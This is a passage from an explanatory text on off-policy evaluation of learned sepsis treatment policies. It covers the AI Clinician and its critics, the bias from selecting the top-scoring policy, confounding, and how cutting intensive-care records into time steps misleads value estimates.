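| 1,000 | 94%, width 2.5 | 94%, width 2.5 |

With 50 trajectories, the model-based intervals were far too wide to be useful, yet they contained the true value only 72% of the time. Coverage rose to 94% with the same number of trajectories when the target policy itself had generated the data, so the shortfall comes from evaluating one policy on another's data. This probably happens because small datasets lack some of the transitions that matter, and resampling can't add them.

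The new method did better on a simpler two-state problem. With 100 trajectories, its intervals were about 11% narrower than those of the whole-trajectory bootstrap and contained the truth about as often. With 500 or more trajectories, the two methods differed little in either environment.

Both environments have few states, complete records and a known behaviour policy, so intervals calculated from hospital data are unlikely to be more reliable than the ones here at the same effective sample size.

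### Why the best candidate's score is too high

An interval that contains the true value 95% of the time for a policy chosen in advance can miss it much more often for a policy chosen because it scored highest. Suppose a hospital scores 96 policies, as many as Tang and Wiens did. Each has a true survival rate of 75%, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the truth, so the chosen policy appears to have a survival rate of about 80%.

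| Candidate policies | Average score of the winner | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 75% |
| 96 | 80.0% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 81.5% | 75% |

In practice, the errors are correlated because all the estimates come from the same patients. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.75, the inflation for 96 policies is 2.5 points, half what it would be with independent errors. A noisier estimator inflates the score more. Ordinary importance sampling has a standard error of 4.6 points in the worked example, and independent errors of that size would add more than 11 points.

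Choosing the policy with the highest estimate can still find a better one. If the true values also vary around 75%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chosen policy's estimate averages about 82% and its true value about 78.5%, so about half of its apparent lead over the average policy is real.

Comparing many policies also makes it more likely that at least one lower bound is too high. In the example where every policy is worth 75%, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 96 independent 95% lower bounds exceeds 75%. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% risk among the 96 policies. Each bound is then about 6.6 points below its estimate instead of 3.3, and all 96 hold at once with at least 95% probability.

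The alternative is to divide the records into three parts, with one for learning the policies, one for choosing among them and one for scoring the chosen policy. The patients in the last part had no influence on the choice, so the score is no longer inflated and averages 75%. It is less precise, because splitting the hospital's original validation records equally between choosing and scoring raises the standard error from 2 points to about 2.8. The last part can also be used only once. If the team dislikes the result, changes the algorithm and scores again, those records have become part of the selection.

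*Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) evaluates policies on real sepsis records. It compares candidates on validation data by their weighted importance sampling estimate and effective sample size, keeps those with an effective sample size of at least 200, and scores the selected policies again on a test set. The validation results largely held on the test set, which suggests they were not due to chance.

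But a test set from the same file can't reveal an error that affects both parts of the file, such as the 15-point overestimate for treating no one when severity is missing. Choosing a policy by its estimate makes such errors more likely to matter, because a policy that the estimator consistently overrates is more likely to be chosen.

### What the tests leave out

Almost none of these tests involve hidden confounding, although it was enough to put policies in the wrong order in simulations by Namkoong and colleagues and by Tennenholtz and colleagues. In nearly all the simulators, the recorded state and action include everything that affects what happens next, so even a human operator's private reasons for an action can't bias the estimate. The shop test also avoids confounding, because software chose the items and logged the probabilities. Voloshin and colleagues say that their benchmark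 doesn't test confounding, or missing coverage, since all their policies gave every action some chance of being chosen.

Simulated data is also cleaner than hospital data. Tang and Wiens point out that their simulator has no measurement noise or missing values, and that its episodes are short. Its time steps are also predefined, whereas an analyst of hospital records has to decide how to divide time into steps, which can introduce errors.

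## The AI Clinician for sepsis and its critics

The AI Clinician is a policy, learned from hospital records, that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues estimated that its choices had a reliably higher value than those of human clinicians. Imperial College London publicized the result in a press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. But nobody had treated a patient with the policy, so its true value was unknown, and researchers have argued ever since about how far to trust the estimate.

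### Building the policy

Komorowski and colleagues learned the policy from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. They tested it on records that Philips, a medical equipment company, had collected from intensive-care units across the United States. After exclusions, they had 17,083 admissions with sepsis from Boston and 79,073 from Philips.

For each admission they took up to 72 hours of data and divided it into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and the drugs already given. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 clusters, which are the states. The actions are the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses described earlier. The reward for a trajectory is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and the discount factor is 0.99.

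The team built a dynamics model by counting how often each action led from one state to another. For each state, they removed actions that clinicians had taken fewer than five times, so that the policy could not recommend them. They then used policy iteration, which starts with a random policy, computes its value in every state, switches each state to the action with the highest predicted value, and repeats until no switch improves the policy.

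The resulting policy gives less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians do. Patients in the Philips records were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%.

### From 500 policies to one estimate

The team estimated the policy's value by weighted importance sampling. They softened the policy, as Tang and Wiens later did, so that it picks an action other than the recommended one 1% of the time. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, each departure from the recommendation still makes a trajectory's weight about 2,400 times smaller, before dividing by the clinicians' probabilities. The estimate therefore still depends mostly on patients whose treatment matched the policy at nearly every step.

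The researchers built 500 policies, each from a different random 80% of the Boston records, and scored each on the remaining 20%. They used bootstrapping to estimate a 95% lower bound on each policy's score and kept the policy with the highest bound. Picking the highest of 500 bounds inflates that policy's score, so its score on the Philips records is more informative. The median estimate on those records was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the clinicians.

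With survival worth +100 and death −100, a value of 84.5 implies that fewer than 8% of patients would die, and only about 2% if stays average 13 steps. The Philips records lacked 90-day survival, so this test used death in hospital, which occurred in 16.4% of patients. Reducing that to either figure by adjusting the doses of two existing treatments would be a remarkable gain. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed. Yet *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to recommendations based on the AI Clinician, still quotes a potential fall in mortality from around 13% to around 5% for such models.

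The team also checked how much the result depended on their model of the clinicians. They kept the policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' probabilities from 500 different clusterings. The policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of the clusterings, so in the other third the evidence did not clearly favour the policy.

### Lower mortality where the doses matched

The paper's other main evidence is a comparison of doses and mortality that doesn't use importance weights. In the Philips records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the recommended ones, and it rose as doses got further above or below them.

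Severity confounds this comparison. In the worked example, a policy of treating no one matches the 500 untreated patients, 80% of whom survived, compared with 67% of the others. The policy therefore passes the test, although it is the worst on the list.

Gottesman and colleagues showed the problem on real sepsis records. They plotted mortality against the gap between the given and recommended doses for a learned policy, a policy that picks doses at random, and one that never treats anyone. All three curves were U-shaped, with the lowest mortality at a gap of zero, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. The way the doses are grouped explains much of this. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so when analysts divide them into quartiles, the typical dose in every group but the top one is close to zero on the scale of the plot. The gap is then almost the same as the given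 dose, whatever the policy, and the curve mainly reflects the higher death rate among patients on high doses.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues pointed out a further weakness in a later defence of their work, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They had averaged the gap between the given and recommended doses over each patient's stay, so a patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. Even so, *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) again reported lower mortality where clinicians' doses were close to its model's.

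### An evaluation that rests on 25 patients

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, published their analysis in May 2018, five months before the AI Clinician paper. They learned a similar policy from the same Boston database, also with 750 states, and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of those patients had received the recommended treatment at every step. Even if all 25 counted equally, an estimated survival rate of 80% would have a standard error of 8 percentage points.

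The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay has fewer chances to depart from the policy. Strange recommendations were only part of the problem, since even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched just 167 patients, whose stays averaged six steps.

The Philips file is about 20 times larger, so at the same rate it would contain roughly 500 matching patients. That would reduce the noise considerably, but most of those patients would still have short stays.

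With so little evidence, the result depended on the choice of estimator. A weighted doubly robust estimator gave the learned policy a higher value than the physicians' policy. Weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no outcome model, showed no clear advantage for the learned policy and gave the highest value to never treating anyone. The dynamics model predicted a value of about 70 for the learned policy, although saving every patient would yield only about 50 with stays of normal length.

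In 2019, many of the same researchers turned these findings into advice for readers of such studies in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. They point out that the effective sample size depends on the policy under evaluation, so readers can't judge it from the size of the database alone. They also warn that confounding is much harder to adjust for in a sequence of decisions than in a single one.

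### Why withholding treatment can score well

The AI Clinician paper included an estimate for a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives fluid or vasopressors. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that this policy outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 models, and asked how leaving septic patients untreated could be better on average.

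A hypothetical example shows how the estimator can produce this result. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are moderately ill, never get vasopressors, and have a 95% survival rate. The other 200 are very ill. Clinicians treat them with 95% probability at each of five decisions, and 60% survive, whereas 10% would survive with no treatment. Expected survival is 88% under the clinicians' policy and 78% under a policy of never treating anyone.

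The chance that a very ill patient goes untreated at all five decisions is about one in three million, so the file almost certainly contains no such patient. Weighted importance sampling therefore gives all 200 very ill patients a weight of zero, including the 80 who died, and estimates that 95% of patients would survive without treatment. This makes the policy look seven percentage points better than the clinicians, when it is actually ten points worse. Softening the policy hardly helps, because the treated patients' weights are still close to zero. Once again, the only sign of the problem is that the average weight is 0.8 instead of 1.

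Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. This is the preference for rare actions described earlier, since nearly all such patients in the records were treated aggressively, and many died. An evaluation that drops these patients will not expose the mistake.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the zero-drug score is misleading, because the estimator keeps only the healthiest patients. They denied that the same bias explained the AI Clinician's score. Their policy gives more vasopressor than clinicians do, and they argued that a strong bias towards untreated patients would have produced a policy that mostly gives no drugs.

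This answers the crudest version of the objection. But importance sampling selects the patients whose care happened to match the policy, and a policy can prescribe plenty of drugs and still match mainly low-risk patients. The reply also leaves the developers with a problem, because the method behind their main claim ranks an obviously bad policy above the clinicians on the same records.

### A disputed re-creation

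Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the AI Clinician. They asked for the code in October 2018 but received a link only days before they published in February 2019, so they worked from the paper's description. They used 5,366 patients from the Boston database who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided time into one-hour steps. About 40% of these patients died, and the best learned policy had an estimated value equivalent to 30% mortality.

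They then looked at this policy's recommendations for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for long periods, and the policy recommended no treatment. They attributed this to the way the evaluation discounts difficult cases and to a reward based only on survival, not on restoring blood pressure.

Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on a different group of patients, and that one "cherry-picked" trajectory proves nothing. Requiring every patient to have received both drugs also removes the decision about whether to start them, which they consider one of the hardest in medicine. They defended the survival reward because trials have found that treatments which improve short-term measurements can worsen survival. The clinicians in the disputed case had also tolerated a very low blood pressure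 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors.

These objections are fair. The re-creation shows that a policy can have a high estimated value and still make an alarming recommendation, but it is poor evidence about the AI Clinician itself.

Jeter and colleagues also raised doubts about the Philips test. The first stage excluded about half of the 3.3 million admissions for missing data, and only 2.3% reached the final analysis. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had deliberately excluded hospitals with unreliable records. A more basic limitation is that clinicians in both databases give more drugs to sicker patients. Testing on a second database can show that a result was not a fluke of the first, but it can't remove the bias this prescribing pattern creates in both.

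The two sides were closer on safety than their tone suggests. Komorowski and colleagues called the system a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and they had already asked for prospective trials in the original paper.

### How much depends on the analyst's choices

If small changes in the analysis produce very different policies, at most one of them can be the best, unless several are equally good. Gottesman and colleagues tested how much the policy changed by clustering patients into 100 states, learning a policy, and repeating the process with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

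Deep learning avoids clustering, but it also involves arbitrary choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) used neural networks to learn policies and concluded that these could improve on clinicians' treatment. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, built a similar system from the records of 7,956 patients and varied one part of the design at a time.

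| Change to the design | Effect on the learned policy |
|---|---|
| Leave past treatment out of the state | Vasopressors at every step, and often high doses of both drugs |
| Four-hour instead of one-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more often |
| Reward based on long-term outcomes | High fluid doses more often |
| A different network to summarise the patient's history | Fluids much more often |
| A different random seed | Large changes in vasopressor use |

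Only the first result has a clear explanation. More fluid helps less if a patient has already had a lot, and such patients are also less likely to get more and tend to do worse. If the state omits past treatment, the better outcomes of patients who get more fluid seem to show that fluid works, when many of those patients hadn't had much yet. The AI Clinician's state includes treatment already given, so this criticism applies more to the deep policies.

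The effect of the random seed is more troubling, because the seed has no medical meaning. Policies from different seeds recommended very different amounts of vasopressor but had similar estimated values. Vasopressor doses may matter little for most patients, in which case the disagreement is harmless, or they may matter a great deal and the weighted doubly robust estimator fails to detect the difference. The records don't show which is true, so a high estimate is weak evidence for any one of these policies.

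Lu and colleagues also compared the learned policies with physicians' decisions by patient severity. For patients with little organ failure, the policies were five to seven times as likely as physicians to recommend vasopressors. For the sickest patients, the policies rarely recommended the maximum dose of both drugs, which physicians commonly gave. One would expect this pattern if the adjustment for severity had failed.

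### Reading individual trajectories

Some checks on a policy don't require an estimate of its value. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its developers' code and looked for two kinds of suspicious case: recommendations much more aggressive than usual care, and patients who died but whom the model predicted would survive under the policy. They used the model to simulate what would happen to such patients under the policy, and compared the simulations with the doctors' notes.

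One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both drugs and were removing excess fluid. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours and a dose of vasopressor, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs.

The state she was in occurs 632 times in the training records. Clinicians took the recommended action only six times, and all six patients survived. They took the most common action, a small amount of fluid and no vasopressor, 161 times, and 13 of those patients died. If the more aggressive recommended treatment made no difference, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. The policy recommended it anyway because six is above the cut-off of five and the algorithm does not otherwise account for sample size.

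Komorowski and colleagues had said that the AI Clinician does not suggest treatments that clinicians almost never gave. They reported that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, clinicians had chosen it 5% of the time or less. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, which make up 26% of the training data. These states had an average of 6.4 observations each of the recommended action, compared with 154.5 of the most common action. In 99 of these states, clinicians usually gave no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87 of them, and a large dose in 49.

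The simulations also ended in implausible ways. Of the simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 53% were still on vasopressors in their last step, compared with 5% of real ones. Doctors wean patients off these drugs before discharge, so a model in which patients routinely recover and leave while still on them misrepresents the drugs' role in treatment. Part of the cause is how the data are divided into time steps.

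A second patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour and later died, after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulations, he survived on restricted fluids and vasopressors. The model had no information about the cancer or the decision to make comfort the goal of his care.

Decisions to stop treatment cause confounding in the opposite direction from severity. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) found in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* that their policy consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time, and much less in the last ten hours. The researchers warn against concluding that the clinicians were wrong, because families had often decided to end treatment and the data did not record it. When such patients die untreated,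 the records make vasopressors look more effective than they are. The AI Clinician's developers excluded patients whose vasopressors had stopped shortly before death, which should catch some of these cases. It would have missed the man with lung cancer, who died more than 12 days after his recorded trajectory ended.

Inspecting trajectories can expose a bad model but can't show that a policy is good. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose extreme cases, so their two patients can't be used to estimate how often the policy errs. They needed the later counts to show that the problems were common. A clinician may also object to a recommendation only because it is unfamiliar.

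### Replaying the same patient

When a patient's stay is simulated under a new policy, the result may differ from the real course because of the policy or because of chance. Michael Oberst and David Sontag tried to separate the two in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). Their method infers what chance events would explain the recorded trajectory, then simulates the stay again under the new policy with those events unchanged.

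Estimating how a particular patient would have fared on a different treatment requires an assumption that no data can test. Suppose 60% of patients survive on drug A and 70% on drug B, and a particular patient died on A. These survival rates are compatible with any chance from 25% to 100% that B would have saved that patient. The chance is 25% if B would save everyone A would save, and 100% if B would save everyone A would fail to save. Oberst and Sontag assume that switching treatment never changes a patient's outcome to one that the switch has made relatively less likely, which gives 25% in this example.

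Ji and colleagues point out that the method had been tried only on synthetic data. It is useful for finding patients whose records should be checked more closely. But if the dynamics model is wrong, for example because it has learned that patients go home on vasopressors, the replay will be wrong too.

### Testing for known hazards

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included three of the AI Clinician's developers, used an approach from safety engineering in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four decisions that are very likely to be harmful and counted how often clinicians and the policy made them in the Boston records.

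| Hazardous decision | Steps where it could arise | How often clinicians did it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no treatment despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

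The first row shows the failure that worried Jeter and colleagues. Clinicians did the same thing in more than half of the cases. Overall, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079, or 7% fewer. It did better than the clinicians on every hazard except the third, where the difference was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which lowered the count to 18,929.

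These counts are more trustworthy than a value estimate because they only require looking up what the policy recommends. But some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions may have been sensible, because low blood pressure often went untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The counts also cover only the situations that patients reached under the clinicians' care, and only the hazards that somebody thought to list. None of the four would include an unnecessary litre of fluid for a patient recovering from surgery.

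The same paper's value estimates are hard to believe. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90, and the clinicians 0. On the original scale of +100 for survival and −100 for death, 99.5 means that almost nobody dies and 0 means that half of all patients do, although the 90-day mortality in the AI Clinician's Boston cohort was about 19%. The middle half of the bootstrap estimates for the original policy was all 99.5, probably because a few surviving patients had nearly all the weight.

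### "Superhuman" results and physicians' judgement

In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* (2022), Böck, Malle and colleagues tried to answer the criticisms of the AI Clinician. They used one-hour steps and a better method for filling in missing values. They also chose among 950 clusterings by how consistently each one separated good states from bad ones in two halves of the data. This avoids one source of inflated results, which is choosing the clustering whose policy scores best. They reported a recovery rate more than 3% higher than the clinicians'.

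The "superhuman" result comes from a simulator built from the transition frequencies in the records. The researchers avoided importance sampling because so few recorded treatment sequences match a given policy. The simulator removes the problem of tiny samples but leaves any confounding by factors that the 53 recorded features miss. Gottesman and colleagues had already obtained an impossibly good result from a model of this kind. "Superhuman" here describes performance in a model of the records, where doctors cannot use what they see at the bedside.

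*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) compared a different sepsis model's value estimate with expert opinion. The model predicts a patient's risk of death under each of 12 treatment plans from the outcomes of similar patients, then recommends the plan with the lowest risk. On 6,928 patients not included in its training data, weighted importance sampling gave the model's policy a significantly higher value than the clinicians'.

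The advantage disappeared in complex cases. For instance, when patients had abnormal signs in several organ systems, the policy's estimate was about 3 points below the clinicians', with a 95% interval from 6.2 points below to 1.4 above. Because the interval includes zero, the policy may not be worse than the clinicians, but its advantage was significantly smaller than in other cases.

The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47% of the time, and those who saw the model's recommendation did so 56% of the time. This difference was not statistically significant, but the physicians who saw the recommendation clearly did much better than if they had always followed it, which would have been optimal only 32% of the time. When the recommendation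 was poor, many chose a similar but better dose.

Expert scores don't measure survival, and the cases were deliberately hard. The result still shows that a policy can beat clinicians on a standard retrospective estimate yet give worse advice than they would in the cases where they most want help. Evaluations of the AI Clinician also estimate what would happen if hospitals always followed it, whereas its developers intended it to advise doctors, who will follow some recommendations and change others.

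In 2018 the developers planned to trial the AI Clinician in UK hospitals, according to the trade report *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*. The later studies described here used old records, simulations or written cases, so none measured whether the policy saves lives.

### Which criticisms apply to other policies

Several of the faults are in the AI Clinician's design, and its developers could fix them. Raising the cut-off from five observations to 50 would rule out treatments based on only six patients. Better handling of the end of a stay should reduce the number of simulated patients discharged while on vasopressors. The developers could also leave out the dose-matching curves and lose nothing, since a policy of random doses passes the same test.

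The sensitivity to arbitrary choices is more widespread, and it affected both clustered states and neural networks. Any team can at least measure it by training the policy many times and checking whether the recommendations agree. Lu and colleagues suggest extracting the recommendations that agree as separate rules, which experts can review and epidemiologists can test with more stable methods.

Evaluating any policy for a treatment that doctors adjust many times according to how ill the patient looks would raise two problems. First, few patients will have received exactly the recommended sequence, so the estimate must rest on a small and unusual group or on a model of what would have happened to the others. Second, the records will lack some of the doctors' reasons for their choices, such as a tumour or a family's decision. Staying close to usual care reduces the first problem but not the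 second, because even a small departure can look beneficial if the patients who received it were healthier in ways nobody recorded.

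## Cutting medical records into time steps

Some of the doctors' reasons are in the hospital's records but disappear when an analyst prepares the data. A nurse may record a patient's blood pressure twice in ten minutes and then not again for two hours, and a doctor may change an infusion at any time in between. The estimators described so far need a regular sequence of states and actions, so analysts usually cut each stay into windows of equal length, which is called binning.

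The AI Clinician's four-hour windows became the convention. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier studies, most of which used four-hour windows. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviews 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, 43 of which had resampled their data to regular intervals. Only three of the 50 had tested a policy in a prospective human trial, and 45 relied entirely on retrospective evaluation.

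### From a chart to states and actions

An analyst has to reduce everything recorded in a window to one state and one action. The state usually contains the average of each measurement. For the action, Sun and Tang add up the fluids and take the highest dose of vasopressor. If a window has no reading, analysts often carry the last one forward. This is accurate for an infusion, which runs at the same rate until somebody changes it, but a blood test from the morning may be badly out of date by the evening.

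Each of these steps loses information. Glucose readings of 3.0 and 9.0 mmol/L average 6.0, which is normal, although the first is dangerously low. Two dose changes in the same window become one. The timing of the entries is also lost, even though a nurse who checks a patient every ten minutes is probably worried. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, points out that this timing reflects both how the ward works and how ill the patient is becoming.

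### A reading taken after the dose

Suppose a patient's chart has these entries, with blood pressure in mmHg. Doctors usually aim for at least 65.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | Blood pressure 75 |
| 08:30 | Blood pressure 50 |
| 09:00 | Doctor starts a vasopressor |
| 10:00 | Blood pressure 70 |
| 11:00 | Blood pressure 75 |

If the state and the action both come from the window between 08:00 and 12:00, the state is the average of 50, 70 and 75, which is 65. The prepared file then shows a doctor starting a vasopressor for a patient with adequate blood pressure, when the doctor was actually responding to a reading of 50. The two later readings partly reflect the drug. A policy that uses this state to decide what to do at 09:00 would need readings from 10:00 and 11:00.

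Researchers call this temporal misalignment. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies its effects in reinforcement learning for sepsis. To see how it can affect an evaluation, suppose two hundred patients arrive with low blood pressure, and doctors toss a coin to decide whom to treat.

| Blood pressure later in the window | Treated patients | Survivors | Untreated patients | Survivors |
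|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 54 | 20 | 18 |
| Low | 40 | 20 | 80 | 40 |

Treatment raises survival from 58% to 74%. But if the analyst uses the blood pressure reading taken after treatment as the state, survival is 90% in the normal state and 50% in the low state, with or without treatment. Outcome models and importance weights fitted to these states then give an estimate of 66% survival whether everyone or no one is treated. The drug works by raising blood pressure, so comparing patients who had the same pressure afterwards removes its whole benefit from the estimate. Coverage still looks fine, and the confounding comes only from the analyst's choice of reading.

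*Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (August 2026) still takes the state and the action from the same window of sepsis records.

### Moving the state back one window

The usual remedy is to take the state from the window before the action, as Sun and Tang do, so that the state before a dose can't include readings taken after it.

But in the chart above, this puts the vasopressor in the earlier window, where the only reading is 75. The next state is the average, 65. The file appears to show a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient with normal blood pressure, which then fell. The reading of 50 that prompted the treatment now comes after it, as though the treatment had caused it.

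Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. They found 39,342 cases in which a high glucose reading preceded an increase in insulin, typically by 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which a low reading preceded a reduction, typically by eight minutes. Realignment reverses the order of the two events when they fall in the same window. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs, and more often with wider windows. That is roughly the expected rate, since two events 14 minutes apart share a one-hour window 77% of the time and a four-hour window 94% of the time if windows start at arbitrary times.

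The count doesn't measure how much each reversal matters, because glucose may also have been high in the previous window, and then the state still contains a reason for the dose. If glucose wasn't high in that window, the analyst has in effect hidden a confounder that the hospital recorded.

Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, described binning as a source of confounding. They simulated a measurement that moves like a weight on a spring, with treatment more likely when recent readings were low. They averaged the readings over windows of 10, 20 or 25 steps and estimated the effects of treatment. When treatment depended strongly on the readings, the two widest windows gave one of the effects the wrong sign. The bias vanished when treatment did not depend on the readings, and a model that kept the original times was accurate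 throughout. The treatments kept their exact times in this test, so averaging the readings was enough to cause the error.

### How long a step should be

Shorter windows lose less detail, but they divide a stay into more decisions. An 80-hour stay has 10 eight-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps, and each step multiplies the importance weight by another ratio.

Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays, 5.9% of which ended in death. They learned separate policies for each window length and evaluated them on about 2,760 held-out stays, using a form of weighted importance sampling. They scored survival as 100 and death as 0, so a policy's value is a survival percentage. The clinicians' policy had a value of 94.1.

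| Step | Estimated value | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 to 97.9 | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.2 | 92.6 to 97.1 | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 | 92.5 to 96.7 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 | 92.0 to 95.7 | 306 |

The estimates rise as the steps get shorter, but the effective sample size falls by a factor of six, and every interval includes the clinicians' value.

Each policy had been tested on data cut into steps of its own length, so Sun and Tang also evaluated each one on data cut at the other lengths. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, for example, they repeated each action four times. On the one-hour data, the policies learned at one, two, four and eight hours scored 95.8, 96.3, 97.6 and 93.3. The four-hour policy's score had an effective sample size of only 26. On the four-hour data, fitted Q evaluation gave all four policies exactly the same value.

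Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies performed best overall and were the most stable. The evidence is weak, since the intervals overlap heavily and the pattern changed when they trained the policies with a different model of the clinicians. The intervals for fitted Q evaluation are much narrower, but some don't contain their own point estimates. The study shows that step length affects both the learned policy and how precisely anyone can evaluate it. Nobody knows the policies' true values, so the study can't establish which one would save the most patients.

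### A simulated trial

Frost and colleagues could measure true values because they used virtual patients, from a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US drug regulator accepts as a substitute for animal studies. A partly trained controller took the place of the clinician, setting the insulin rate at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and produced ten million recorded steps.

The researchers prepared these records in four ways. One version kept the natural decision times. Another, called interpolation, treated every ten-minute step as a separate decision, so an hour on one dose became six decisions. The other two averaged the data over two-hour or four-hour windows, with the state taken from the preceding window. The researchers trained policies on each version 50 times with each of three algorithms, then tested them on six virtual patients not used in training. The table shows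 the results for the two reinforcement learning algorithms and omits the third, which only imitated the clinician.

| Preparation of the records | Performance when run | Fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural decision times | Better than the simulated clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Ten-minute decisions | Modestly better with one algorithm only | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour windows | No better than the clinician | Much too high |
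| Four-hour windows | Worse than the clinician | Much too high |

Policies learned from records cut into four-hour windows performed up to 60% worse than those learned from the unprocessed records. For policies learned from binned data, fitted Q evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. A hospital relying on those estimates could have started a trial of a policy that performed worse than its own doctors.

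The evaluation used the same records as the training, which can inflate an estimate. That alone can't explain the result, because the same procedure gave fairly accurate estimates for the unprocessed records. But binning leaves far fewer records to learn from, so overfitting may have contributed.

The trial also does not isolate the damage that binning does to the data. The policies ran in settings where decisions came every ten minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours, never every four hours, so part of the four-hour policies' poor performance may come from using them on the wrong schedule. A real hospital would make the same mistake if its doctors consulted such a policy whenever they needed advice. The simulated clinician's timing was also random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues add that their simulator has few measurements, which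 may make it unusually sensitive to lost information.

### Why the test records don't reveal the fault

Training and test records prepared the same way have the same fault, so testing on new patients doesn't reveal it. In the example with 200 patients, the estimated survival rate if everyone were treated would again be about 66%, although 74% would survive.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) uses the first ten four-hour windows of 13,943 sepsis stays to test a method for handling missing rewards. It compares the method's estimates with those from fitted Q evaluation on the complete rewards. This is a reasonable test of how well the method handles missing rewards, but an error caused by the windows would also affect the reference values, because they come from the same prepared records.

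Running a policy on data cut into time steps of a different length, as Sun and Tang did, can show that an estimate is fragile but not that it is right, since both versions may lack the same information. An analyst who still has the original times can do better by counting how many readings in each state came after the dose, or how many doses are missing the reading that prompted them. If the hospital released only the data already cut into steps, nobody outside it can check this.

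### What a release has to preserve

Lee and colleagues worked out exactly which details a simplified data set must keep to evaluate a policy for a single decision. Let $h$ be the full history before the decision and $w(h,a) = \pi_e(a \mid h)/\pi_b(a \mid h)$ the importance weight, where $\pi_e$ is the target policy and $\pi_b$ is the policy that produced the data. The target policy's value can be recovered if, for each action, all histories that share a simplified record have the same weight. Otherwise, it can't be recovered for some outcomes.

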